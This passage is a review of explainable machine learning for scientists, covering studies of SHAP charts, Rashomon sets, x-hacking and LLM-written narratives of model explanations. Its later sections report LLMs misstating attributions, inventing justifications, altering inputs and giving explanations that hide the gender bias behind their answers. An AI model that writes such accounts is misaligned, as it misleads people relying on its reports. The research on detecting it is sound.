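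Kaur, Nori and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with rearranged labels that made the least important features appear the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they found the explanations just as reasonable and were just as willing to put the model to use. About two thirds of all respondents rated the model as ready. One respondent, looking at genuine SHAP charts, approved of a higher predicted income for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit, an explanation that did not come from the chart.

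GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and with less mental effort. This is some reason to prefer a model that charts can show directly, if it predicts well enough. But the study used charts from 2020, and its participants knew machine learning better than they knew American incomes. Domain scientists know their subject better than they know machine learning. An economist would probably find the spike at 38 odd, but might not guess that it came from a routine for filling in missing values.

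### Understanding a chart and trusting a model

A larger study, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), compared six types of chart by showing people seven loan decisions from a model biased against women. The model approved 24% of the men and 1.4% of the women in a test set. Each of the 438 participants in this part of the study saw only one type of chart, and every type showed the same feature contributions in the same order. The researchers asked participants what the model would decide, which feature mattered most, which features pushed the decision each way, whether the model seemed biased and how much they trusted it.

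| Chart | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (bars for each feature) | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall (stacked arrows) | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot (one divided bar) | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 (coloured table) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| ICE curves | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who understood the model better tended to trust it slightly less (a correlation of −0.28), apparently because they noticed the bias. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Once perceived bias was accounted for, comprehension had no clear effect on trust.

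ICE curves scored low partly because participants had to rank features to answer the comprehension questions, which the curves were not designed to help with. Most participants were also new to machine learning, and just seeing "sex" among the features of a loan model may have made them suspect bias.

Three further experiments, which brought the total to 818 participants, tested cause and effect. Showing exact values when the user moved the mouse over an ICE curve raised comprehension by 0.68 standard deviations and lowered trust by 0.26. Replacing the biased model with a fairer one raised trust by 0.44. The last experiment changed only the chart. Compared with a stripped-down version, a busier one with ICE curves that popped up over each feature lowered perceived bias by 0.27, raised trust by about 0.2 and hardly changed comprehension.

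That last result should worry anyone who builds interfaces for scientists, because many of these interfaces add linked views in the same way. An extra panel can make a faulty model look better. Studies of explanation interfaces measure users' trust more often than any other outcome, but a rise in trust may be a bad sign if the model has a fault that users should have found.

### Why explanation methods disagree about one model

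Even a careful reader has trouble when two charts of the same model conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 84% of them had met such conflicts in their daily work. For *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who used 16 different feature-attribution techniques. About half had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4% because rigorous research supported it.

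The methods often disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a model predicts a 0.80 probability of ice for clouds colder than −20 degrees and 0.20 for all others. Half the clouds in the dataset are colder than −20 degrees, so the average prediction is 0.50. For a cloud at −35 degrees, SHAP compares the prediction with the average and gives temperature +0.30. *LIME*, another popular method, makes many small random changes to the case, runs the model on each and fits a straight line to the results. If the changes stay within a few degrees, every prediction is 0.80, so the line is flat and temperature gets zero. Both answers are correct. Temperature explains why this prediction is above average, but a slightly warmer cloud would get the same prediction.

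Other conflicts come from approximation. Exact Shapley values take too long to compute for most models, so KernelSHAP estimates them from a sample of feature combinations, and a small sample gives noisy scores. TreeSHAP calculates the values efficiently by using the structure of decision trees. The two methods can also fill in missing features differently, which can shift credit between correlated features, as it did with altitude and temperature in the alpine plant example.

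### Rules and attributions in one grid

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) shows users the conflicts between explanation methods by putting four explanations of one random forest on the same screen. The first uses the rules in the forest's decision trees. Each path from the top of a tree to an end point is a rule, such as "if cloud cover is below 30% and the temperature is below −25 degrees, predict class A". For each class, the software counts how many rules involve each range of each feature. The other three explanations come from TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, which the software runs on cases held back from training, averaging the scores within each range.

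All of this goes into a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each range of values. Red cells raise the chance of the chosen class on average, and blue cells lower it. A square on each cell grows with the number of rules. The user sees three grids side by side, one for each attribution method, with the same squares on all three. The explanations agree where the colours match and the squares are large. The user judges this by eye because the software doesn't measure agreement.

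Kathirgamanathan and colleagues applied XALIGN to ice in clouds. They compared five months of observations with output from ICON, a physics-based weather model, and identified 2,148 events in which ice appeared in both, only in ICON or only in the observations. They trained a random forest of 100 trees to classify the events by these three types, using 32 features such as temperature, cloud cover and the height of the event. A meteorologist could use the result to look for conditions in which ICON goes wrong. Both types of mismatch were associated with little cloud cover, but ice only in ICON was associated with low temperatures and ice only in the observations with higher ones. The three attribution methods showed much the same pattern.

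The rule counts were harder to interpret. The minimum height of an event had large squares for all three classes, but its cells were mostly pale. This happened because each rule counts once, however many events it applies to. Suppose a single tree sorts 2,000 events with 40 rules. The first split uses temperature, so temperature is in all 40 rules, and it moves each event's predicted probability by 0.15. Minimum height is used in 15 splits near the ends of the branches, each of which applies to 20 events and moves their probability by 0.05. Each of those splits leads to two end points, so minimum height is in 30 rules, three quarters as many as temperature. But it affects only 300 events, so its average effect over all 2,000 is 0.0075, a twentieth of temperature's.

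Kathirgamanathan and colleagues conclude that the forest depends heavily on minimum height without this feature pushing its predictions towards any one class. The counts are not enough to support that conclusion, because minimum height might instead raise the probability for some events in a range and lower it for others, making the average appear pale. Shuffling the values of minimum height and measuring how much worse the forest predicts would help to resolve the question.

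In their other case, a standard dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, TreeSHAP and LIME gave a clearly negative score to applicants without a checking account, while KernelSHAP scored them close to neutral. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP are both supposed to estimate Shapley values for the same forest, so the difference probably comes from sampling error or from how they fill in missing features. A user who saw only one grid would have no reason to check for either cause.

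Three experts, two in visualisation and one in meteorological data, each tried the cloud-ice version in a single think-aloud session. All three said the interface would help them avoid over-trusting a model, but nobody measured whether they relied on the forest less when it was wrong. Only one agreed with the statement "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. They could see which features mattered but not how the features worked together. The meteorologist, who knew least about explanation methods, found it hard to connect the rules to the attributions, yet a weather interface most needs to work for this kind of user. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary and suggest adding plain-language summaries.

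### Why agreement is not proof

When several methods agree, the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues claim only this, and warn that the model may still be incorrect, unfair or wrong about causes. The methods are all applied to the same model, so their results will all reflect its mistakes. In the alpine plant example, the model used only altitude. Marginal SHAP attributes the predictions to altitude, and so would LIME if it varied altitude and temperature separately. Agreement between TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP is even weaker evidence, because both compute much the same quantity.

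During training, developers can also adjust how much explanation methods will disagree about a model, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows. Reducing disagreement may make the model simpler to explain, but if training rewarded agreement, that agreement isn't independent evidence that the explanations are right.

### Putting the explanations in order

When an interface shows every explanation at once, users have to work out which one answers their question. Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) argue in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis* that any single explanation covers only one aspect of a model, so an analysis should move through a sequence of complementary explanations, with each result prompting the next question. Their "grammar" describes which kinds of explanation can usefully follow one another.

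For the alpine model, an ecologist might start by asking which features raised the prediction at a single site. SHAP attributes the increase entirely to altitude. Surprised by this, the ecologist could ask how the prediction would respond to temperature, and get the flat ICE curve. A partial dependence plot, used to check whether this holds elsewhere, is also flat over all sites. Finally, the ecologist plots temperature against altitude and finds that one almost determines the other. Only this last plot, which isn't an explanation of the model, shows that the data can't separate the effects of the two features.

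Baniecki and colleagues report that users in their study made better decisions and were more confident when given a sequence of explanations. The better decisions matter more than the confidence, because the data scientists who missed most of the planted problems were also confident.

### Many models, one score

So far there has been one model and several explanations. But the same data usually support many different models that predict about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the *Rashomon effect* in 2001, after a film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, define the *Rashomon set* as

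$$R=\{f\in F:\ L(f)\le L(f^*)+\epsilon\}$$

where $F$ is a class of models (all decision trees with up to three levels, say), $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$, $f^*$ is the best model in the class, and $\epsilon$ is the chosen margin. If the best tree has an error of 0.100 and the margin is 0.005, the set contains every tree with an error of at most 0.105. The margin is a judgement, and a wider one lets in more models and more disagreement. It makes little sense to set it below the uncertainty in the measured error itself.

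Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *Performance is not enough*, built an example in which the truth is known. They generated data from the formula

$$y=\sin\!\left(\frac{3x_1+x_2}{5}\right)+\text{noise}$$

and gave four models the features $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$. The third feature isn't in the formula, but each pair of features has a correlation of 0.9. On new data, all four models explained 72.9% of the variation in $y$ and had the same typical error, 0.354. Their partial dependence plots differed:

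| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True formula** | strong, levels off at the extremes | a third of the weight of $x_1$ | no effect |
| **Linear model** | strongest, a straight line | less than a third of $x_1$ | small and negative |
| **Decision tree** | strong, levels off | not used | not used |
| **Random forest** | strongest | about half of $x_1$ | about half of $x_1$ |
| **Neural network** | strong | as strong as $x_1$ | changes direction |

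Each model gets something wrong. The linear model comes close on the relative weights but misses the curve, while the tree captures the levelling-off but leaves out $x_2$. The forest assigns importance to $x_3$ because each of its trees chooses from a random selection of features, and $x_3$ is a good substitute when $x_1$ is not in the selection. A scientist who had trained only the forest would have reported an effect of $x_3$ that doesn't exist.

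Error bands don't prevent this. Biecek and colleagues drew 95% bands around each curve, and for most values the bands of different models don't overlap, so at most one of the curves can be right at those values. The bands that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend for scientific inference rely on the training procedure getting the right answer on average, and most of the procedures here evidently don't.

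Biecek and colleagues designed the data and controlled the random seeds to make the scores match, so the quartet shows that equally good models can differ, but not how often they do. Such differences can also occur with real data. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of model on credit records and got similar accuracy from each. Scrambling one measure of debt increased the error of a logistic regression by 23%, but did not change the error of an additive model that predicted slightly better.

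More data helps up to a point. Poiret and colleagues trained well-performing models on growing samples from five public datasets and compared the models' SHAP scores. The scores varied widely with fewer than 128 cases and gradually converged as the samples grew. Many laboratory datasets have no more than 128 cases. Collecting more data from the alpine region, however, would never separate altitude from temperature.

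### Interfaces for comparing models

For some simple classes of model, software can now list the whole Rashomon set. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced an algorithm that finds every small decision tree within the margin. There can be thousands, so *TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) provides an interface for browsing them. It draws the set as a *sunburst*, a disc made of rings. The innermost ring shows the first question in each tree, with more space for questions that lead to more trees. The next ring shows the questions that follow. Clicking on a question narrows the disc to the trees that contain it. Users can filter trees by accuracy, size or features, open several side by side, and save favourites with notes on why they chose them.

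In one demonstration, the disc holds 1,365 trees that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, all with an error within 5% of the best. More than half begin with the number of prior crimes, and a search for trees that never use prior crimes finds none. This is a much stronger result than a high SHAP score in one model, because it covers every good tree of that kind. Another search finds 33 trees that use neither age nor sex, so a good prediction doesn't require them. For the alpine data, about half the trees on the disc would begin with altitude and half with temperature, so a user could quickly see that the data don't favor either one.

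TimberTrek only handles decision trees with two possible outcomes, few features and few levels, which rules out many scientific problems. Its two demonstrations use invented users, so there is no evidence yet of how real users would choose among trees.

*VAR* (Yuanzhe Jin, 2025) draws each model as a dot instead. The user picks two measures as the axes, and colour shows a third. The aim is to find models that do well on a requirement that training ignored, such as coping with missing measurements. For example, a meteorologist whose humidity sensor often fails could look for an accurate model that doesn't need humidity. One mode also colours the space between the dots by interpolation. With 152 models on screen, this makes broad patterns easy to see, but the colours between the dots don't represent actual models. The other mode colours only the dots, which makes it safer for choosing a model.

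Scientists who use automated machine learning (AutoML) are especially likely to overlook the Rashomon effect, because the software trains many models and then recommends the best. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) presents ARSA ML, a dashboard that also shows the models that perform almost as well. The user chooses a performance measure and a margin, and sees which models fall within that margin of the best, how their predictions differ and how each ranks the features.

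Two of the dashboard's numbers are easy to confuse. *Ambiguity* is the share of cases on which at least one near-winner disagrees with the winner, and *discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if the user switched to a single near-winner. Suppose there are ten peptides and two near-winners, one of which disagrees with the winner only on the first two peptides and the other only on the third. Ambiguity is then 30% and discrepancy is 20%. The dashboard can also show the range of predictions for a single peptide, perhaps 35% to 80%, whereas the AutoML software would have given only the winner's 42%.

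Woźnica and colleagues are chiefly concerned about *x-hacking*, which means choosing a model for its explanation after seeing the results. They measure the opportunity for it with a score:

$$\text{XHack}=1-\max_{j}\ \frac{\text{near-winners that rank feature } j \text{ in their top } k}{\text{all near-winners}}$$

If the feature that appears most often in the near-winners' top three does so in 8 of 20 models, the score is 0.6. On 28 datasets, scores for the popular AutoML package AutoGluon were mostly close to zero with small margins, while those for H2O, another popular package, were clearly higher. The comparison isn't quite even, because memory problems forced the researchers to limit H2O to 20 models.

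They also take a score of zero to mean that nobody could manipulate the explanation without losing accuracy, but a zero requires only that all the near-winners share one highly ranked feature. All 20 models could put temperature in their top three and differ on the other two features, so someone could still choose a model that gave a convenient explanation about humidity or wind.

### Should experts choose the model that fits what they know?

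Rudin and colleagues see the Rashomon effect mostly as good news. If many models predict equally well, experts can choose one that also respects what they know about the subject, such as that a risk should never fall as a certain measurement rises. With the whole set computed in advance, they can do this in minutes, without retraining a model after every objection. (Other tools let experts edit a model directly.)

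The best argument for letting experts choose among equally good models is that they know things that aren't in the dataset. An ecologist who has read about transplant experiments may know that the alpine plant responds to temperature. Choosing a temperature model doesn't reduce accuracy in the region, and it gives far better predictions once the climate warms. An automatic procedure based only on error would have had to choose at random.

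But the choice doesn't provide any new evidence for the expert's belief. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of one hypothesis over another after seeing some data are the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio that compares how well each hypothesis predicts the data. If the altitude model and the temperature model predict the data equally well, that ratio is 1. An ecologist who began with odds of four to one in favour of temperature should still have those odds after choosing the temperature model. Seeing temperature at the top of its SHAP chart shouldn't change them either, because the ecologist chose the model that ranks temperature first.

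The danger is greatest when the expert is wrong. A large Rashomon set is likely to contain a model that fits the mistaken belief, and its accuracy will not reveal the problem. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents checked explanations against expert knowledge, making it the most common method. Anyone free to switch between equally good models can usually find one that passes this check. The result may look the same as x-hacking even if the expert acted in good faith, and the published paper would omit a surprising relationship that half of the good models had picked up.

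How to use expert knowledge therefore depends on what the model is for. If the aim is to predict, it makes sense to use that knowledge and say so. If the aim is to learn something new, the expert should write down what they expect before opening the interface, then report how many of the good models agree with it. Reporting that "temperature comes first in 700 of 1,365 trees and altitude in the other 665" is more honest than showing only the favourite tree. The comments that TimberTrek stores with each saved tree could also record why the expert rejected the others.

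The rejected models are also useful for planning experiments. The cold valley is worth visiting because the temperature and altitude models make different predictions there. A chemist could rank candidate peptides by how much the runner-up models' predictions differ, and make one of the highest-ranked.

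## Turning explanations into written narratives

XALIGN's developers suggested adding plain-language summaries, which a large language model (LLM) can write. The LLM turns the output of an explanation method, usually a table of SHAP values, into a paragraph. The paragraph is easier to read than the table but may not match it, which adds to the existing risks that the explanation doesn't match the model and the model doesn't match the world.

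### From a table to a paragraph

A typical system runs the trained model on one case, computes the SHAP values and puts the few features with the largest ones into a prompt for the LLM. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) gave the LLM four features, each with its SHAP value, its value in this case, its average in the training data and a short description. Their prompt also describes the dataset, explains SHAP and gives the predicted probability. The instructions are to write about ten sentences that make the importance and direction of each feature clear and briefly suggest why each one might matter.

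A SHAP table doesn't explain why a feature affects a prediction, so the LLM has to supply the reasons. In one example, a model predicts whether a player on a football team will win the man-of-the-match award. The LLM writes that the team's low number of shots hurt its chances, which comes from the table, and that shots are a sign of dominant play, which comes from its general knowledge. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such additions *assumptions*, and they cannot be checked against the table.

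An LLM can also explain its own answers, but that is a different task. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates, a woman and a man, was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and character. When the researchers swapped the genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of the explanations mentioned gender. To measure this kind of unfaithfulness, the researchers had to experiment on the LLM. They changed one detail at a time and compared each detail's effect on the answers with how often the explanations cited it.

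A narrative of SHAP values describes a separate model whose attributions are already in a table, so a program can check the text against the table line by line. This check doesn't test whether the SHAP values represent the model accurately, and if they don't, a narrative that matches them perfectly will also misrepresent the model.

### What makes a text a narrative

Software could print each feature in a sentence with its contribution to the prediction. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) call this a description and argue that people understand narratives better. They define a narrative as text that has a continuous structure, states causes and effects, reads fluently and uses a varied vocabulary. In their example, a model classes a loan applicant as a good risk. The description lists the credit amount (+0.13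 towards bad risk), the applicant's age (−0.12) and three features with smaller contributions. The narrative begins with the credit amount, presents age as a counterweight, adds the other three features and concludes "as a result" that the applicant is a good risk.

They measure these properties with seven scores based on *perplexity*, which expresses how hard a language model finds it to predict each next word of a text. A perplexity of 15 is roughly what you would get if the model had to guess among 15 equally likely words every time. One score shuffles the sentences and records how much the perplexity rises:

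$$\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{shuffled}}-\text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}{\text{PPL}_{\text{ordered}}}$$

For the loan narrative, perplexity rises from 15.10 to 22.89, a score of 0.52. For the description, it rises from 4.65 to 6.49, a score of 0.40. The description scores lower because order matters less in a list. The fluency score is the squared share of distinct word pairs divided by the logarithm of the perplexity, which gives 0.31 for the narrative and 0.25 for the description. The other five scores are based on how quickly the text becomes predictable as sentences accumulate, adjusted for repeated word pairs, connectives, causal phrases, variety of words, or verbs.

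On six datasets, these scores separated LLM-written accounts from filled-in templates more consistently than ordinary text statistics did. Cedro and Martens didn't test whether readers understand high-scoring texts better. To show that ordinary statistics can be misleading, they wrote a deliberately empty paragraph in which "the outcome is what it is". But from the figures they give, this paragraph gets 0.31 on their own fluency score, the same as the real narrative.

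None of the seven scores compares the text with the SHAP table. In one of the paper's sample texts, a negative SHAP value for age lowers the applicant's risk, while negative values for renting and loan length raise it. These statements can't all be right, yet the method that produced them was among the three strongest.

A narrative can also imply things that SHAP did not compute. In the loan narrative, the model "starts by looking at" the credit amount, but a Shapley value averages over every order in which the features could be added, so no feature comes first. The causal phrases are even riskier for scientists, who may read them as describing a mechanism in nature.

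### Checking the text against the table

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues check a narrative with another LLM, which reads the text without seeing the SHAP values. For each feature it records the rank, the sign and the value that the text gives. A simple program then compares these with the table and calculates three accuracies, each of the form

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{entries that match the table}}{\text{entries that the text supplies}}$$

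If a model gives a peptide a below-average chance of crossing a membrane, an LLM might explain the prediction like this: "The main reason is the peptide's five exposed nitrogen–hydrogen groups. Its two benzene rings have the second-largest effect, and they raise the prediction. Its high mass of 1,100 daltons lowers the prediction, and its ring of nine amino acids lowers it slightly."

| Feature | SHAP value | Rank in table | Rank in text | Sign in table | Sign in text |
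|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed N–H groups (5) | −0.15 | 1 | 1 | − | − |
| Mass (1,100 daltons) | +0.07 | 2 | **3** | + | **−** |
| Benzene rings (2) | +0.05 | 3 | **2** | + | + |
| Ring size (9) | −0.02 | 4 | 4 | − | − |

All four values are correct, so value accuracy is 100%. The sign for the mass is wrong, so sign accuracy is 75%. The text also ranks the mass too low, which moves the benzene rings up a place. This one misplaced feature counts as two errors, so rank accuracy is 50%.

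The accuracies don't reflect how much harm each error does. The rank error hardly matters here, because 0.07 and 0.05 are close. The wrong sign could lead the chemist to make the peptide lighter, even though its mass raised the prediction.

The check works only if the extraction is reliable. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values in 60 tables before an LLM wrote about them, and the checker flagged all 60 narratives. This was an easy test, since a shuffled table usually produces several errors and the checker needed to find only one. The checker also flagged 8 of 60 narratives written by the researchers, and 7 of those contained mistakes or ambiguous wording. In this comparison, the LLMs got between 96% and nearly 100% of signs right, and the researchers got about 97%.

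### Agents that revise the text

He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, made this check part of the writing process. An LLM *narrator* writes the text. An *evaluator* extracts the ranks, signs and values, compares them with the table and reports which features have errors. In some versions, a *critic* adds instructions, such as to change an effect from negative to positive or to move a sentence. The narrator then rewrites the text, and the cycle repeats until the evaluator finds no errors or the process reaches its limit on rounds.

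He and Martens started with 100 narratives, choosing the worst of four batches that an older DeepSeek model had produced. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both narrator and evaluator, and no critic, the number with errors fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Other combinations did worse. The table shows how many of the 100 narratives still had reported errors after two revisions.

| LLM | Evaluator only | Evaluator and LLM critic | Evaluator and rule-based critic | LLM critic and coherence agent |
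|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 7 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 5 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 12 | 28 |

Claude and GPT-5 could apparently work out the corrections from the SHAP table in their prompt, while the other three needed a critic to state them explicitly. The *coherence agent* in the last column checks for awkward transitions and gaps in logic, but its advice undid much of the correction and made the text less faithful to the table. It suggested grouping similar features, which broke the order of importance, and sometimes reversing a feature's effect to match common sense. With Mistral, rank accuracy fell from 90% to 75%.

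When He and Martens allowed nine revisions with the rule-based critic, most of the LLMs stopped improving after two, and Llama needed about six. By the end, average accuracy over ranks, signs and values was between 98.3% and 99.8%. Most of the remaining errors came from the evaluator misreading vague wording. If a text gives one feature a "slight" effect and another a "minor" one, a reader can't tell which ranks higher.

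The same evaluator guides the revisions and scores the result, so any error it misses remains in the text and isn't counted. He and Martens did not study missed errors because the earlier test with shuffled tables had found none.

### Plausible falsehoods

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) includes a fluent paragraph by an LLM about a high-risk borrower. The LLM wrote that the borrower's age, income, home ownership and plan to fund a venture all raised the risk, but in the attributions it had received, age, income and the venture lowered it. It also left out the loan amount, which had raised the risk.

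*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) counted such errors across a much larger set of cases. The researchers selected 400 people who had received unfavorable decisions from a model, 100 each from datasets on credit, employment, school performance and law-school admission. They had five LLMs explain each decision using its three most important features, and a sixth extract the claims from those explanations. When the researchers checked 100 of the extractions by hand, 94 were entirely correct.

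| LLM | Values correct (%) | Signs correct (%) | Ranks correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

In 86% of the sign errors, the LLM presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the decision against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call this a *plausible falsehood*, a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values. The two small models made this error with more than half of all favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

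Some of these falsehoods arise because the LLM's prior expectations override the table. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience always worked in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 narratives, on the grounds that greater experience goes with stability and commitment, which is a sensible belief about employees in general but not what the model being explained had computed.

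Others arise because the LLM misstates the facts to justify the outcome. The school model flagged any student with at least a 10% chance of failing, so it could flag someone whose leading features all pointed towards a pass. This happened to a third of the flagged students in the study. Two of the LLMs then invented reasons, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". In some cases GPT-4o mini changed the input, telling employees who had outside job offers that they had few. A chemist could have the same problem with a peptide whose predicted value is low although its three leading features all raised it. It would be accurate to write that these features don't account for the prediction.

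Such errors also cluster in particular groups. GPT-4o mini gave the most important feature the correct sign for 37% of women and 70% of men, because more women than men in the employment data had one to five years of experience. In a chemical dataset, the errors might fall mostly on one family of molecules. Reading more narratives about that family would then make the false pattern look better established.

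Stronger LLMs make fewer of these errors, and models newer than the five in the study will probably do better still. But a laboratory with unpublished compounds may prefer to run a small model on its own computers, and the small models were the least faithful.

### How a surprising result disappears

Scientists often consult an explanation hoping to find something unexpected. A narrator that writes what is expected instead of what the explanation shows will be accurate only where the explanation matches what the scientist already believed.

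Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested whether LLMs report explanation tables faithfully by reversing the signs and the order of importance in the tables before passing them to the LLMs. In a reversed table, scoring goals might lower a team's chance of an award. A faithful LLM would repeat this, and its signs would match the original table only by mistake, at most about 4% of the time. Between 15% and 31% of the signs matched the original because the LLMs had changed them back without mentioning it. In the student data, the LLMs most often corrected the number of past failures, a feature whose reversed effect is especially hard to justify.

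Those LLMs date from 2024, and few real discoveries are as implausible as goals hurting a team. But Van den Bulck and colleagues found the same tendency with unaltered data. In their German credit records, having no checking account, no known savings or a "critical" credit history sounds bad, yet all three counted in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never described these effects correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 described them correctly 80% to 94% of the time, although Claude got 98% of all the signs in that dataset right.

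Overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 95 of 100 attributions have the sign chemists expect and 5 don't. If an LLM reverses 1% of the expected signs and 30% of the unexpected ones, its overall sign accuracy is still 97.6%, but it misreports almost a third of the attributions that could point to a discovery. Researchers who test LLM narrators for scientific use should report accuracy on unexpected signs separately.

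Revision helps because the evaluator compares signs without regard to whether they make sense. In He and Martens' study, revision corrected most of the counterintuitive effects that the first drafts got wrong. In one persistent error from the first drafts, the LLM wrote that a lack of family support lowered a student's predicted chance of passing, when it had actually raised it. It would be safer still to have ordinary code write the direction of each effect and let the LLM connect the sentences. If an LLM keeps reversing a feature's sign, the feature's effect probably contradicts common belief, and an interface should show it to the scientist first.

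### Reasons taken from the chemical literature

Chemists want to know why a feature matters, and the LLM's general knowledge is a poor source for specialised subjects. XpertAI, the tool presented in *Human interpretable structure-property relationships in chemistry using explainable machine learning* (Wellawatte and Schwaller, 2025), takes the reasons from published papers instead. It trains an XGBoost model on the chemist's data and averages SHAP values over the dataset to find the most influential features. It then searches a collection of papers for passages about those features and the property of interest. GPT-4o uses the passages to write an explanation with citations.

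At least in principle, this order of work separates the choice of features, which comes from the model, from the reasons, which come from the literature. The prompt instructs GPT-4o to say so when the search finds nothing. In one case, SHAP had picked out the descriptor "symmetry function G1" as relevant to the width of the pores in metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals of metal and organic parts. GPT-4o wrote that the descriptor might affect the pores through the arrangement of atoms, but that the documents contained no explicit relationship between the two. A chemist can see from this that the feature came from the model and that the reason is a guess.

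Other accounts don't separate what came from the data from what came from the literature. The one on solubility supports a single claim with "the SHAP analysis and literature", so a reader can't tell which part came from which source. XpertAI does show the SHAP plot and the model's errors alongside the text, so the reader has a way to check.

Five graduate students in chemistry scored XpertAI's accounts, ChatGPT's answers and plain SHAP plots on five problems, and on average they preferred XpertAI. Eight of ten citations were accurate. Wellawatte and Schwaller also report a "precision" for the hypotheses, but it measures consistency across five generated versions of each account. They counted how many versions gave a feature a positive effect and how many gave it a negative one. Four positives and one negative score 0.6, and five positives score 1, even if the true effect is negative. Neither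 this score nor the students' ratings shows whether the effects described in the text have the same signs as the SHAP values.

*NEURON* (2026), a system that writes clinical explanations from SHAP values and retrieved literature, has a similar gap. Its narratives had a coverage score of 0.942 over 30 runs, meaning that they mentioned the features behind most of the total attribution, but a narrative could get the same score even if it reversed the sign of every attribution.

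Support from the literature is also weaker evidence than it looks. XpertAI starts with the features the model used and then searches the literature for reasons they might matter. The chemical literature is so large that this search could find a reason for almost any feature. A useful control would be to give the tool random features and see whether chemists rate the resulting accounts lower.

Wellawatte and Schwaller included one case they expected to fail, predicting the flammability of organic compounds from only 63 training examples. XpertAI still produced a complete account, which contained no warning and ended with a promise of "a comprehensive understanding" of the molecular characteristics involved. The students noticed that something was wrong and rated the account below ChatGPT's answer on everything except how specific it was to the data.

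### Better text, no better decisions

Even a faithful narrative may not help its reader. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested narratives about forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. In one task, readers judged which of four ranges a forecast's error fell in. With the SHAP values and the model's usual error, they chose correctly 41.7% of the time. With a narrative added, the figure was 39.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. Narratives didn't improve accuracy on any of the five tasks, but they did raise confidence. A control with uninformative text suggested that the mere presence of text caused this increase.

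GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 stood in for human readers, so the results may not apply to scientists. But the results are consistent with the earlier experiment on loan decisions, in which a busier chart raised people's trust without helping them understand the model.

Most worryingly, when a week's data looked unlike anything in the training set, LLM readers with a narrative were less likely to flag the forecast as unreliable, apparently because the text made the odd inputs sound reasonable. Software can guard against this by checking whether a case lies within the model's applicability domain before calling the LLM to write a narrative. If the case lies outside, the interface should show a warning instead.

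## Asking a model questions in conversation

A written narrative covers what its prompt specified, but the reader may want to know something else. A chemist who learns that exposed nitrogen–hydrogen groups lowered a peptide's prediction might next ask what methylating one of them would do, or whether the model treats larger rings the same way. In a conversational interface, the chemist types these questions and gets answers about that particular model.

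### What happens between question and answer

Suppose the chemist types "Why is the score for peptide 17 so low?" In most current systems, the software sends an LLM the question, the conversation so far and a list of functions, with what each one computes and the inputs it needs. The LLM chooses the function that explains a single prediction and fills in "peptide 17". Ordinary code then runs SHAP on the permeability model and returns a table of values, which the LLM puts into words. If the chemist then asks "And with a methyl group on the second nitrogen?", the LLM has to work out that this is still about peptide 17 and call a different function, which edits the molecule and runs the model again.

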